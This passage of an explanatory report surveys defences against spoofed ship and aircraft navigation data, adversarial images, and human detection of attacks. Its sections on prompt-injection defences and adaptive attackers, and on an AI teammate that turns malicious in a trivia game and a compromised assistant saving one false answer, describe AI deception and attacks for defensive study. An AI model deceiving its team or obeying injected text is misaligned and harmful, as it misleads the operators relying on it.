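Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, applied a residual check to the AIS tracks of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They flagged reports that were more than 5 kilometres from the predicted position, gave a speed above 60 knots or placed the ship on land. They counted an episode only if at least 70% of a ship's reports in a half-hour window were flagged. They then looked for places where many ships had such episodes together.

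They found 31 hotspots, at least 22 of which had strong evidence of GPS spoofing. One was the part of the Red Sea where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025. The same false pattern had appeared there in January.

Nobody has a record of where all these ships really were, so Raymaker and colleagues couldn't calculate a hit rate. To estimate false alarms, they looked at 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. The method flagged fewer than 1% of vessels in every port, and fewer than 0.1% in the typical port. These rates are impressively low for more than two months of data, given that the textbook test flags 1% of individual reports.

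To keep false alarms low, the method is designed to ignore shifts of less than 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than 30 minutes and attacks that affect a single ship. The ship near the closed area could therefore falsify its own position without appearing in the results. The method is much more useful for deciding which waters the officer should distrust than for judging one vessel.

Even a regional pattern can mislead. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), another tool that searches AIS data, flagged events around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may be faults in the data.

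### Power and direction

GPS signals reach the ground weaker than the background noise in a receiver. The receiver's automatic gain control, which adjusts amplification to suit the incoming power, therefore hardly changes unless something adds power to the band. In *Detecting False Signals with Automatic Gain Control* (2012), Borowski, Isoz and colleagues proposed an alarm that triggers when the gain drops more than two standard deviations below normal. They drove a car towards a transmitter that rebroadcast GPS signals on a Swedish test range. In all such tests, the alarm triggered well before the receiver reported a false position. They concluded that the alarm would make spoofing no more of a threat than jamming.

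A real attack was harder to detect. Kriezis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Spoofing Detection and Characterization Using Low-Cost Receivers*, analysed data from two receivers on a ship bound for Haifa in summer 2024. About 10 kilometres from the Israeli coast, the ship's reported position jumped to Beirut airport. The gain control couldn't register the start of the spoofing because jamming had already driven it to its limit. The table shows which checks worked.

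| Check | Receiver switched on during the attack | Receiver already running |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in position | Failed | Worked |
| Gain control | Failed | Failed |
| Strength of each satellite's signal relative to noise | Worked | Worked |
| Jump in measured distance to satellites | Failed | Worked |
| Jump in the receiver's clock | Failed | Worked |
| Frequency shift from satellite motion | Failed | Failed |

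Checking signal strength worked because the fake signals were implausibly clear for a heavily jammed area and their strength stayed constant as the satellites moved across the sky. Most of the other successful checks depend on catching the moment when the attack begins, so they stop working if a crew restarts its receiver during an attack.

Kriezis and colleagues also tried an algorithm from an aviation standard. It was 94% accurate on one receiver, with 4% false positives, and less than 13% accurate on the other. They judged the 94% a coincidence, because that receiver was apparently rejecting some signals for another reason and the algorithm reacted to the low number of satellites. The test covered only one ship and one kind of attack, but it is a good warning against relying on a single accuracy figure.

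Extra power proves that something is transmitting in the band, but it could be a jammer. Direction is more specific evidence of spoofing because real satellites are spread across the sky, while a single spoofer's signals all come from one place. In their 2023 survey *GPS Spoofing on UAV*, Restivo, Dodson and colleagues point out that a receiver needs several antennas to measure direction, but that an attacker would then have to transmit from several places. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) uses simulations to test a similar method, in which a group of drones pools its receivers to look for the pattern that a nearby transmitter leaves across them. Both methods can show that a signal has the wrong source, but neither can recover the true position.

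### Signed satellite data

Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, lets receivers check that its navigation data is genuine. The service, called OSNMA, became operational in July 2025. Galileo attaches a code to the data and, a little later, releases the key needed to check it. A forger who doesn't yet have the key can't produce a valid code.

Navigation message authentication protects the data in a satellite signal but not the signal's timing, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance to each satellite. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) states that the service does not by itself guarantee an authentic position. It also restricts the service to uses that don't affect human safety.

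An attacker can rebroadcast genuine data with a delay, and a receiver may accept it and still calculate a false position. The spoofer near Haifa could already copy live data. Its signals carried correct GPS orbital information, and most updates appeared within 18 seconds of the real ones. The receiver's clock is another weak point, because the receiver must check whether data arrived before the data's key became public. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes attacks that exploit this dependence.

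Use of Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA, is growing. New trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a compatible tachograph since December 2025, and Romania is among the first countries to require authenticated Galileo positions on new patrol vessels, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). A planned service will also authenticate the ranging signal, which would close much of the gap OSNMA leaves.

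### Checks on images

A crafted-input detector looks for signs that someone has altered an image to fool a classifier. One common method is to blur or compress the image slightly and classify it again. An attacker's changes are precisely tuned, so this small disturbance often undoes them and the label changes back. An unaltered photo of a tanker will usually still be labeled a tanker. A changed label shows that the classification is fragile, which can result from fog as well as tampering. Detectors also do worse against attacks that change only a classifier's confidence, as the 2024 tests described earlier showed.

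Certified robustness gives a mathematical guarantee instead. In the earlier example of a simple classifier with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.001, changing every pixel by up to *e* brightness levels moves the score by at most 10 × *e*. If a photo of a tanker scores 30 points below the threshold for the label "fishing boat", no attack that changes each pixel by less than 3 levels can produce that label.

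Modern classifiers are too complex for this sum, but there is a way round it. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each one and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would get that label, the label is safe against any change smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and *p* = 99%, the limit is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. On a 10,000-pixel image, that covers a change of about 1.5 levels out of 255 on every pixel, but not a change of a single pixel from black to white, which has a size of 1.

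A pattern painted on a ship's hull would easily exceed this limit. The guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same, so a label can be certified even if the system has mistaken a tanker for a fishing boat.

### Signed records of origin

In September 2024, the lighthouse authorities of the UK and Ireland tested digital signatures for AIS. They broadcast a virtual buoy, which exists only on ships' displays, and sent a signature on a separate radio channel. They then simulated an attack by broadcasting a false version that marked safe water on the opposite side. The ship's own equipment couldn't read the signature and replaced the genuine buoy with the fake, as *Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026) reports. A test system on the same ship verified the genuine buoy and rejected the fake.

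A valid signature proves that the holder of a secret key sent the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true. A transponder would sign a false position if its GPS receiver were spoofed or its crew falsified the data. Signatures would help most against invented ships such as the Khat Shekan, provided the authorities gave keys only to real vessels.

The *Report on the Workshop on Radionavigation and Radiocommunication* (2026) from IALA, the international body for marine navigation aids, calls countermeasures to AIS spoofing urgent and suggests a strategy to get ships and shore stations to adopt authentication. The signatures in the trial travelled over VDES, a newer radio system. Draft rules would let ships carry VDES in place of AIS from January 2028, according to IMO's *Sub-Committee on Navigation, Communications and Search and Rescue (NCSR), 12th session*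 (2025). Until most ships sign their messages, an officer can infer very little from a missing signature.

Cameras can sign photos in a similar way, together with a record of the device, time, place and later edits. If a ship's operator claims that AI generated the patrol crew's photo, this record is strong evidence against the claim. But a camera will also sign a photo of a fake image on a screen, and the recorded location may come from a spoofed receiver. Many genuine photos have no record, because the camera didn't make one or a website removed it.

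### Defences for text that a language model reads

When an assistant reads five reports together, a false one can influence how it interprets the other four. It is safer to have the model answer from each report separately and then count the answers. One planted report can then change only one of the five answers, and an attacker needs three for a majority. The system can also compare the majority answer with a source outside the reports, such as radar.

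Voting has two weaknesses. It counts three good-faith reports as three votes even if they all take the ship's position from the same spoofed AIS feed. And if the ship has just turned, the latest patrol report may be the only correct one, but the older reports will outvote it.

Prompt injection needs other defences, because the attacker's text contains instructions as well as claims. A screening model can read each document first and block anything that looks like an instruction to the assistant. Another approach limits what the assistant can do. For example, one model plans the work from the officer's request without access to the documents, while another reads the documents but can't act. Ordinary software then allows or refuses each action by fixed rules.

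Moving the decision out of the model seems to help. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine defence set-ups against more than 20,000 attacks by an AI system that tried to make a model reveal secrets and learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user saw it, prevented all leaks, over 15,000 attacks.

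That result is more encouraging for protecting secrets than for helping the watch officer. A filter can search for a secret because its designers know what the secret is, but nobody can give it a list of ships' true positions. A filter that looks for forbidden words or actions also wouldn't catch a summary that leaves out the latest patrol report. A program could at least list every document the assistant fetched and highlight those that its summary doesn't cite.

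### Detecting a malicious AI teammate

Sometimes the assistant is the source of the false input. The AI assistant in *Learning to Lie*, described earlier, turned against its team partway through a trivia game. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) gave records of those games to other language models and asked whether the assistant was malicious. The records included the players' chat, everyone's answers and how players divided their points, but not the trivia questions.

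Half of the longer samples were malicious, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On ten-round samples, o3 was right 82.0% of the time and GPT-4.1 81.2%, while GPT-4o did no better than chance. On five-round samples, o3 scored 82.4%. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, initially classified every five-round sample as harmless. After training on 50 examples, it scored 82.6%.

Single rounds were harder to classify. Without extra training, every model labeled every round harmless. After training on 50 single rounds, GPT-4.1-mini caught all the malicious ones, but it also flagged honest ones at a rate of 0.178, apparently 17.8%. To reduce false accusations, the researchers called an assistant malicious only after three flagged rounds, which gave an accuracy of about 78%. This rule would not suit an assistant used all year, because at that rate an honest assistant would be flagged three times in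 about 17 rounds on average.

It is also unclear whether the models saw the correct answers. According to the paper they did not, but the instructions in its appendix include the correct option for each round. With that information, counting each assistant's wrong answers might have worked better than the models did. The honest assistant was wrong about 25% of the time, and the malicious one attacked in 260 of 375 rounds, or 69%. If each attack was a wrong answer and the attacks were evenly spread, a rule that flags any assistant with five or more wrong answers in ten would be right about 93% of the time. The attacks became more frequent late in the game, so the real figure could well be lower. Still, the paper's claim that simple rules don't easily identify the attacker needs better support.

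These models are much less capable than today's, which may detect more false inputs. But an operations centre could rarely give a model the correct answers as quickly as the game did.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of false tracks and raises a false alarm on 2% of genuine ones. How much the officer should trust an alarm depends on how common false tracks are. The table shows the results for 10,000 tracks.

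| False tracks | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 180 | 84% |

The detector is equally good in every row. An officer who dismisses an alarm is right about 95% of the time in quiet waters, but would be wrong 84% of the time in waters with heavy spoofing. The centre therefore needs an estimate of how common false tracks are in its area, which hotspot maps like those by Raymaker and colleagues can help supply.

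A second detector also helps. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, its alarm multiplies the odds that the track is false by 0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5. In the first row, a second alarm raises the chance that the track is false from 4.5% to 69%. The gain is much smaller if one cause can set off both detectors, as jamming might do to a power check and a residual test.

### When the attacker adapts

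The 95% hit rate holds only for attacks like those in the detector's tests. An attacker who learns to evade the detector might cut the hit rate to, say, 20%. If 1 track in 10 is false, the share of alarms that are correct would then drop from 84% to 53%, and the share of false tracks among those that raise no alarm would rise from 0.6% to 8.3%.

Many tests of prompt-injection defences use a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can see that an attack has failed and change it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) includes a test that adapts in the same way. When an injection hidden in a web page fails, one component analyses the failure and another rewrites the injection for the next attempt.

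Detectors have done badly against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks got past every detector tested, even when several were used together. The detectors were still useful because they stopped some simple attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites this result and another study, in which adaptive attacks beat all eight defences tested with success rates above 50%.

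Newer models resist attacks better but are not immune. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% when the attacker had the full query budget. A resistance rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. An opponent probably can't send the operations centre 150 versions of a patrol report and read each reply, but can practise on the same model if it is publicly available.

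Systems that restrict actions may hold up better than systems that try to recognise bad text. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* proposed a test in which the attacker knows the system's rules, and described the outcome as still unknown.

On current evidence, text detectors do not hold up against an attacker who adapts. There is less evidence about sensor checks. Sabir and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew their detector, and Kriezis and colleagues expect that small adjustments to signal power could make spoofing much harder to detect. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that the defences that last tend to rely on things an attacker can't easily fake, such as where material came from. A physical example is a signal that an attacker would have to transmit from several places at once.

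A sensor check can also limit an attacker who evades it. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker who wants to stay hidden and can therefore turn a drone flying north only as far as north-east or north-west at each step, because a sharper turn could give the attack away. The 20-metre drift near the closed area is similarly limited. At one report a minute, the attacker needs an hour to move the ship 1.2 kilometres, and a single good radar fix in that hour could expose the error.

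## How well people notice an attack

Automatic checks miss some attacks, and a person still has to decide what an alarm means. The watch officer may therefore see a false position with no alarm, or get an alarm when the position is correct. Researchers have put air force officers, drone operators and pilots in similar situations. The experiments are small, and they are hard to compare because some count correct decisions while others mainly measure response time or ask people how suspicious they feel.

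### Suspicion and low trust

An officer can doubt the ship's AIS position without suspecting anybody. *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) reviewed research from psychology, marketing, neurology and several other fields. It defined suspicion as being uncertain, thinking harder than usual (for example, about other explanations for something that doesn't fit), and seeing a possible intent to harm, all at the same time. By this definition, an officer who puzzles over a jumping track but considers only receiver faults is not suspicious. An officer who is certain of an attack is no longer suspicious either, because suspicion requires uncertainty.

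The table compares suspicion with trust, distrust and paranoia. The row on paranoia follows *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017), a report for the US Air Force.

| State | What the officer thinks of the AIS position | What the officer probably does |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | It is right | Uses it |
| Distrust | It is wrong, or too unreliable to use | Ignores it |
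| Suspicion | It may be wrong, and someone may have made it wrong | Looks for evidence either way |
| Paranoia | Someone has falsified it, whatever the evidence | Rejects anything that supports it |

Low trust is a judgment about how good a source is, whereas suspicion is uncertainty about what someone intends. According to Bobko and colleagues, trust inhibits suspicion and distrust can trigger it. An officer whose assistant has given good answers for a year therefore has little reason to wonder who else might be influencing the assistant.

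In *The Role of Human Operators' Suspicion in the Detection of Cyber Attacks*, Hirshfield, Bobko and colleagues (2015) describe suspicion as the link between people's normal work and their ability to detect and react to an attack. On this view, an officer who never becomes suspicious carries on as usual while the attack succeeds. This doesn't mean that a more suspicious officer catches more attacks.

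Calhoun and colleagues studied what makes people suspicious by having 261 students choose routes for a simulated military convoy. A program recommended one of three routes, and the researchers warned all the students that enemy agents might have hacked the program. Suspicion was generally highest among students who got only bad advice and lowest among those who got only good advice. The researchers had expected it to be highest among students who got a mix of good and bad advice, because a mix leaves people most uncertain.

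Busy students were less suspicious. The busiest had to calculate fuel needs by hand and choose a route within 15 seconds. Workload accounted for about 3% of the variation in suspicion and the quality of the advice for about 5%, which are both small effects. Workload had no significant overall effect on how strongly students felt that someone was misleading them. Busy students may have been less suspicious because they had less time to think.

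Two other studies in the same research programme suggest that suspicion depends on other people and changes over time. In one, with 31 participants, people became more suspicious after a group discussion, especially if the group included a researcher's accomplice who voiced suspicion. In preliminary results from the other, with about 370 participants, suspicion rose, levelled off and then declined. One wary colleague could therefore make a whole watch more suspicious without adding any evidence, and that suspicion might fade before an attack came.

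### Sensitivity and response criterion

Two officers who report the same number of attacks may differ greatly in skill. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell an attack from normal conditions, and the response criterion is how much evidence they need before they report an attack. Both ideas come from signal detection theory, which sorts yes-or-no decisions into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* describes the theory as a widely used way to evaluate people, machines and combinations of the two.

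The usual measure of sensitivity is

sensitivity = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, as in the calculation for certified image labels. A person who can't tell attacks from normal conditions has the same rate of hits and false alarms, and so a sensitivity of zero.

Suppose that officers each judge 100 falsified tracks and 100 genuine ones.

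| Officer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Sensitivity | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 50 | 50 | 7 | 93 | 1.5 | 143 |
| Suspicious | 77 | 23 | 23 | 77 | 1.5 | 154 |
| Very suspicious | 93 | 7 | 50 | 50 | 1.5 | 143 |
| Relaxed, with a radar display | 84 | 16 | 7 | 93 | 2.5 | 177 |
| Suspicious and distracted | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.6 | 120 |

The very suspicious officer catches 43 more false tracks than the relaxed one, but also rejects 43 more genuine ones. The two are equally good at telling false from genuine, and differ only in their criterion, which is how readily they call a track false. The radar display in this example gives the officer better evidence, so hits rise with no extra false alarms. The distracted officer in the last row has more misses and more false alarms than the relaxed one, and a change in criterion alone can't cause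 both.

Which criterion is best depends on the cost of each error and, as with automatic detectors, on how common attacks are.

Fabricated video involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. In the NATO exercise described earlier, planners missed a fake and acted on it. In the study of the Russo-Ukrainian war, some people raised a false alarm by calling real footage a deepfake. Neither account includes both a hit rate and a false alarm rate. Both are needed to judge how well people recognise synthetic media, because a viewer who called every video fake would never miss one. Researchers therefore have to test people on a mix of real and fabricated videos and report both rates.

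### Air force officers and an unmanned vehicle

*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) applied suspicion theory to 32 US Air Force officers in eight missions with an unmanned ground vehicle. A program called a sentinel monitored for cyber attacks and alerted the officer, but in some missions it missed an attack or raised a false alarm. *System-Aware Cybersecurity* (Beling, Horowitz and colleagues, 2016) describes the vehicle as a remotely controlled truck and the missions as ranging from training in the United States to conflict in the Middle East.

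Gay and colleagues scored each team of an officer and a sentinel on how desirable its decision was and how long it took. Teams with more suspicious officers performed significantly worse. The table shows the main results for each condition.

| | Sentinel alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Suspicion rose. | Suspicion rose, and officers looked for more information and took longer. 17.2% of responses were less desirable, and 21.9% showed over-reliance. |
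| **No attack** | The alert alone did not raise suspicion. 95.3% of responses were highly desirable. | Normal conditions. |

The percentages are consistent with 64 responses in each condition, the number 32 officers would produce in two missions each. When the sentinel missed an attack, that would mean 11 less desirable responses and 14 cases of over-reliance, or 39% of responses if the two groups don't overlap. When it raised a false alarm, 61 responses would have been highly desirable, leaving only 5% that were not.

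In this experiment, the sentinel's misses did much more harm than its false alarms. But the officers had few chances to tire of false alarms in eight missions, and they would have many on a real watch. The scores also rate how well the officers responded, and an officer can respond well to a false alarm without realising that it is false.

Suspicion may not have caused the poor performance. An attack without an alert makes a mission difficult, which could both raise suspicion and worsen decisions. The scoring also penalizes a suspicious officer who stops to check, even if the check leads to the right answer.

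Beling and colleagues report early findings from the experiment that are harder to explain by scoring alone. As suspicion increased, officers raised more false alarms and also missed more attacks. If suspicious officers had simply been more willing to say "attack", they would have missed fewer. The pattern looks more like that of the distracted officer in the earlier table. But Beling and colleagues give no numbers for these findings, and difficult missions could produce the same pattern.

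Accounts of how suspicion affected speed appear to conflict. Beling and colleagues report that response times rose with suspicion. Gay's dissertation from the same research, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which would normally mean that suspicious officers were faster. It also reports a direct relationship between response time and performance. Both of Gay's findings would agree with Beling and colleagues' account if Gay uses "response time" to mean a score on which faster answers rate higher.

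In the dissertation, an alert did not make officers suspicious by itself, but it could lead them to search more widely, and what they found could then make them suspicious. The value of an alert therefore depends partly on whether the watch officer has other information to search. An alarm beside the ship's AIS position is more useful if the officer can quickly open the radar track and patrol reports.

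### Drone operators who compared a camera with a map

Drone operators often have a second source for the drone's position, because its camera doesn't depend on GPS. If the map puts the drone over a harbour while the camera shows a motorway junction, the reported position is false. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) used simulated drones to study how well people make this comparison.

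Thirty-six people aged 19 to 34 each took part in two 18-minute sessions, controlling three drones in one and six in the other. Their main task was to count road intersections at each target, and they also steered the drones around hazards. Each person received 15 warnings that a particular drone might be under a spoofing attack, and 7 of these were false. In a real attack, the drone turned at least 30 degrees off course, and the warning came 10 to 20 seconds later.

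The participants recognised 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false warnings, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.8. They made more than 80% of these decisions correctly in 47 of the 72 sessions (65%), including 23 sessions with no mistakes. Guessing would have been right about half the time. The participants had no special training in spotting spoofing, though those who played video games more often did better. Still, twelve participants lost at least one drone to the attacker.

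Some landmarks went with better results than others.

| Landmark | Share of right decisions |
|---|---|
| Unusual road patterns | 86.1% |
| Distinctive buildings | 80.7% |
| Borders between land and sea | 79.6% |

People also used road patterns most often, in 59.3% of cases. Road patterns may have helped because a complicated junction shows both where the drone is and which way it is pointing. But participants chose their own landmarks, so road patterns may simply have been available in the easier cases.

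Zhu and colleagues also modelled the operators' behaviour, inferring from their actions which stage of a check they had reached. They found two dominant strategies, which did not differ significantly in correct detection. Operators who took longer over their checks were right less often (a correlation of −0.375). Difficult cases probably took longer and also led to more mistakes, so the correlation doesn't mean that operators should hurry.

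The spoofing checks did not noticeably harm the main task of counting intersections. Counting accuracy had almost no correlation with the time people spent on checks or how often their checks were correct. However, people who spent more time counting did somewhat worse at recognising attacks (a correlation of −0.275). Doubling the number of drones had no significant effect on either task, but average damage from hazards rose from 9.6 to 31.4 on the simulator's scale. A trial that measured only those two tasks would have missed this increase.

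The main limitation is that every attack came with a warning, so the experiment shows how well people can check an alarm, not how well they notice an attack on their own. Another limitation is the assumption that the attacker could not alter the camera picture. A sudden turn of 30 degrees is also much easier to see than the slow drift described in the previous section.

For the watch officer, the nearest equivalent is checking the radar after a residual test raises an alarm. The drone results suggest that the officer could do this fairly well while busy with other work, at least if the falsification is large and the radar is reliable.

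### Pilots with and without alarms

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested thirty student pilots, from beginners to qualified instructors, who got no warning. The pilots flew a simulated Cessna 172 in three scenarios. One falsified distances, times and the course to follow, leading them towards the wrong airport. Another showed a false speed and course on the approach to Tampa in poor visibility, leading them towards the wrong one of two parallel runways. In the last, the speed display fell to zero soon after take-off.

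The pilots took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond. At 100 knots, an aircraft flies about 2.4 kilometres in that time. A ship at 15 knots would move only 360 metres, so the same delay would matter much less to the watch officer.

| Experience | Pilots | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners without a licence | 7 | 52.3 seconds |
| Private licence, some with an instrument rating | 14 | 46.9 seconds |
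| Commercial licence or instructor rating | 9 | 42.0 seconds |

Pilots who responded quickly did not necessarily diagnose the problem correctly. All the pilots seemed to assume at first that an instrument had failed. Many looked for information to confirm that guess, and experienced pilots did this about as often as beginners. Experienced pilots were more likely to radio for help when unsure. They also coped significantly better overall (p = 0.005).

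Durieux and colleagues sorted outcomes into success, failure and danger, but did not report what share of pilots detected the spoofing. A success rate would not give that share, because a pilot could succeed by staying on course without working out what was wrong.

The paper reports a ten-second difference in response time between beginners and the most experienced pilots, but this result needs confirmation because the statistical test does not seem to match the experiment. The paper uses a significance threshold of 7.71, which belongs to a test with 1 and 4 degrees of freedom (numbers that depend on how many groups and people a test compares). A test of three groups with 30 pilots in total would have 2 and 27 degrees of freedom and a threshold of about 3.35.

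Pilots also had some reason to blame failed instruments. In two scenarios, the simulator changed the indicated airspeed. Aircraft measure this from air pressure, so GPS spoofing would not normally affect it. Durieux and colleagues still counted it as a failure if pilots concluded that the airspeed indicator had broken and ignored the instruments that were still correct. In a real aircraft, it would have been sensible to suspect a broken indicator first, but not to ignore the other instruments.

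The simulator made the task too easy in one respect, because it could not falsify the moving map. Pilots in the first scenario could find their true position by looking at this second screen. A real GPS attack would probably have falsified the map as well. However, real pilots would have had help from air traffic controllers and some automatic warnings.

Earlier results were also mixed. *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which pilots identified most of six kinds of attack on navigation and flight management systems. In another study it cites, pilots monitored their instruments less well when under attack, but warnings helped.

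An attacker can also trigger false warnings. Smith and colleagues tested three attacks in a simulator on 30 pilots qualified to fly the Airbus A320. In the first, false aircraft set off collision warnings. In the second, false radar pulses set off a command to pull up shortly before landing. In the third, the attacker moved the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, so that a pilot who followed it would touch down too far along.

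All three attacks led to disruption, such as abandoned landings, unnecessary avoidance manoeuvres and diversions to other airports. They also made pilots distrust the affected systems. In each scenario, at least a third of the pilots switched the system off.

Switching off a collision warning system that keeps raising false alarms is understandable, but it removes the warning about the next real aircraft. The pilots had noticed that something was wrong, but the attack still deprived many of them of a safety system. Similarly, an attacker who can trigger the alarm on the AIS display often enough may get the watch officer to mute it.

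### Incompetent or compromised?

The student pilots in Durieux and colleagues' experiment, who had no warning of an attack, mistook one for a fault. People can also make the opposite mistake. In the convoy experiment by Calhoun and colleagues, the students, unlike the pilots, had heard that the program might be hacked. Nobody had hacked it, but students who got worse advice were more inclined to think that someone was misleading them. The quality of the advice explained about 11% of the variation in their ratings of this suspicion.

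The comparison is only weak evidence that people see what a briefing has prepared them to see, because the tasks were very different and neither experiment varied the warning. To test the idea, researchers would have to give two groups the same bad advice and warn only one of them.

*Integrity-Based Trust Violations within Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, says a machine can lose people's trust either by seeming incompetent or by seeming to lack integrity. The paper adds that research on trust in automation had considered only incompetence, and calls for work on integrity as well. This distinction matters in practice when an AI system works for an attacker, whether or not the system has anything like motives.

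The distinction matters because the officer can often work around incompetence. An assistant that is poor at recognising small boats in rain may still be reliable about tankers on a clear day, and the officer can judge from its record roughly how far to trust it. If an attacker controls the assistant, a good record on tankers is not a safe guide, because the attacker may be saving a false answer for one important tanker.

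An incompetent assistant and a compromised one can look the same to an officer, because both place ships wrongly and both can explain their answers fluently. The main clue is the pattern of errors, since errors caused by an attacker should serve the attacker. But a pattern takes time to appear, and it may have an innocent cause.

Suppose the officer learns that the assistant made ten errors last month, and that eight of them placed an intruder outside the closed area. Suppose also that a merely incompetent assistant makes half its errors in that direction and a compromised one makes 90%. This record is 4.4 times as likely if the assistant is compromised as it is if the assistant is merely incompetent. If the initial chance of compromise was 1%, it is now about 4%.

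Skewed training data could explain the record just as well. An uncompromised assistant trained mostly on lawful traffic might make 80% of its errors in the same direction, and it would then produce this record about 1.6 times as often as the compromised one. An attacker who needs only one false answer would leave no pattern to detect.

If a second system watches the assistant, people also have to judge whether that system is under attack. Beling and colleagues report that when the sentinel's developers ran trials with drone operators at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, the operators asked how they would know that the sentinel was not under attack. They were also unsure how to respond to an alert, wondered about the aircraft being prepared for later missions, and wanted to be able to call a cyber expert. An expert could look at evidence that the display doesn't show, such as who has changed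 the assistant's software or what material it has read.

The US Army has begun to support research on this kind of diagnosis. The University of Michigan's *Vehicle Controls & Behaviors* describes a project, started in 2025, to help operators of autonomous ground vehicles detect and diagnose attacks on the vehicles' sensors. The researchers plan to develop threat detection models, and displays that show alerts, the vehicle's status and possible countermeasures without overloading the operator.

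## Combining human and machine judgments

A watch officer may never find out whether the assistant is incompetent or compromised, but the centre can still organise the work so that one attack is unlikely to mislead them both. The officer and the assistant can start from different evidence, the officer can record a judgment before seeing the assistant's, and either of them can trace each report to whoever first observed the ship.

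### Two reports that may share a source

Suppose the officer thinks there is a 20% chance that the ship is in the closed area, which is odds of 1 to 4. A port office and a fishing vessel then each report that it is inside. Each report is four times as likely if the ship is inside as if it is outside. If the reports are independent, the officer multiplies the odds by 4 twice:

1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or odds of 4 to 1, which is 80%.

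If the port office merely repeated the fishing vessel's message, the second report adds nothing:

1/4 × 4 = 1, or even odds, which is 50%.

In the earlier example, the officer needed more than 75% confidence to send the patrol boat. The decision therefore depends on where the port office got its information, and the office may not give its source in the report.

The officer will often suspect copying without being able to prove it. The table assumes that a reporter says "inside" for 80% of ships that are inside and 20% of ships that are outside.

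| Chance that one report copies the other | Confidence that the ship is inside |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 74.5% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% |

Even a 10% chance that one reporter copied the other is enough to keep the boat in harbour. Two independent reporters would both be wrong about a ship outside the area only 4% of the time, but if one copied the other, both would be wrong 20% of the time.

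To trace a report, the officer asks who observed the ship, with what, and when. A fishing crew that saw the hull made its own observation, but a port clerk who looked at a tracking website only passed on the AIS position. If the fishing crew also took the position from an AIS display, both reports count as one AIS report. The assistant could group reports by original observation and count each group once, though an attacker can also fabricate an original observation. There seems to be little experimental evidence on how well people or AI systems trace reports under time pressure, so the case for tracing them rests mainly on the arithmetic.

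### Separate evidence and separate judgments

A centre can prevent some of this dependence before any reports arrive. For example, the assistant could work from AIS and written reports while the officer starts with radar and a call to the patrol crew.

Suppose the odds that a ship is inside start even, and AIS and radar each shift them by a factor of 4 toward the position they report. An attacker falsifies the AIS position to put the ship inside, while radar correctly puts it outside. If the officer and the assistant each use both sources, they both put the probability that the ship is inside at 50%, and the case looks merely uncertain. If the assistant uses only AIS and the officer only radar, the assistant says 80% and the officer says 20%. The combined evidence still gives 50%, because separating the sources adds no information, but the gap shows that AIS and radar conflict about this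 ship. The drawback is that the officer and the assistant each judge from less evidence, so each will be wrong more often alone.

Recording the officer's judgment first solves a different problem, the anchoring described earlier. Several recent experiments support this order. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read user reviews of products and an AI summary, then reported their attitude to the product and whether they intended to buy it. The summary influenced them more when it came first, whereas the reviews had the same influence in either position. These were matters of taste, so the experiment doesn't show whether the summary led people into error.

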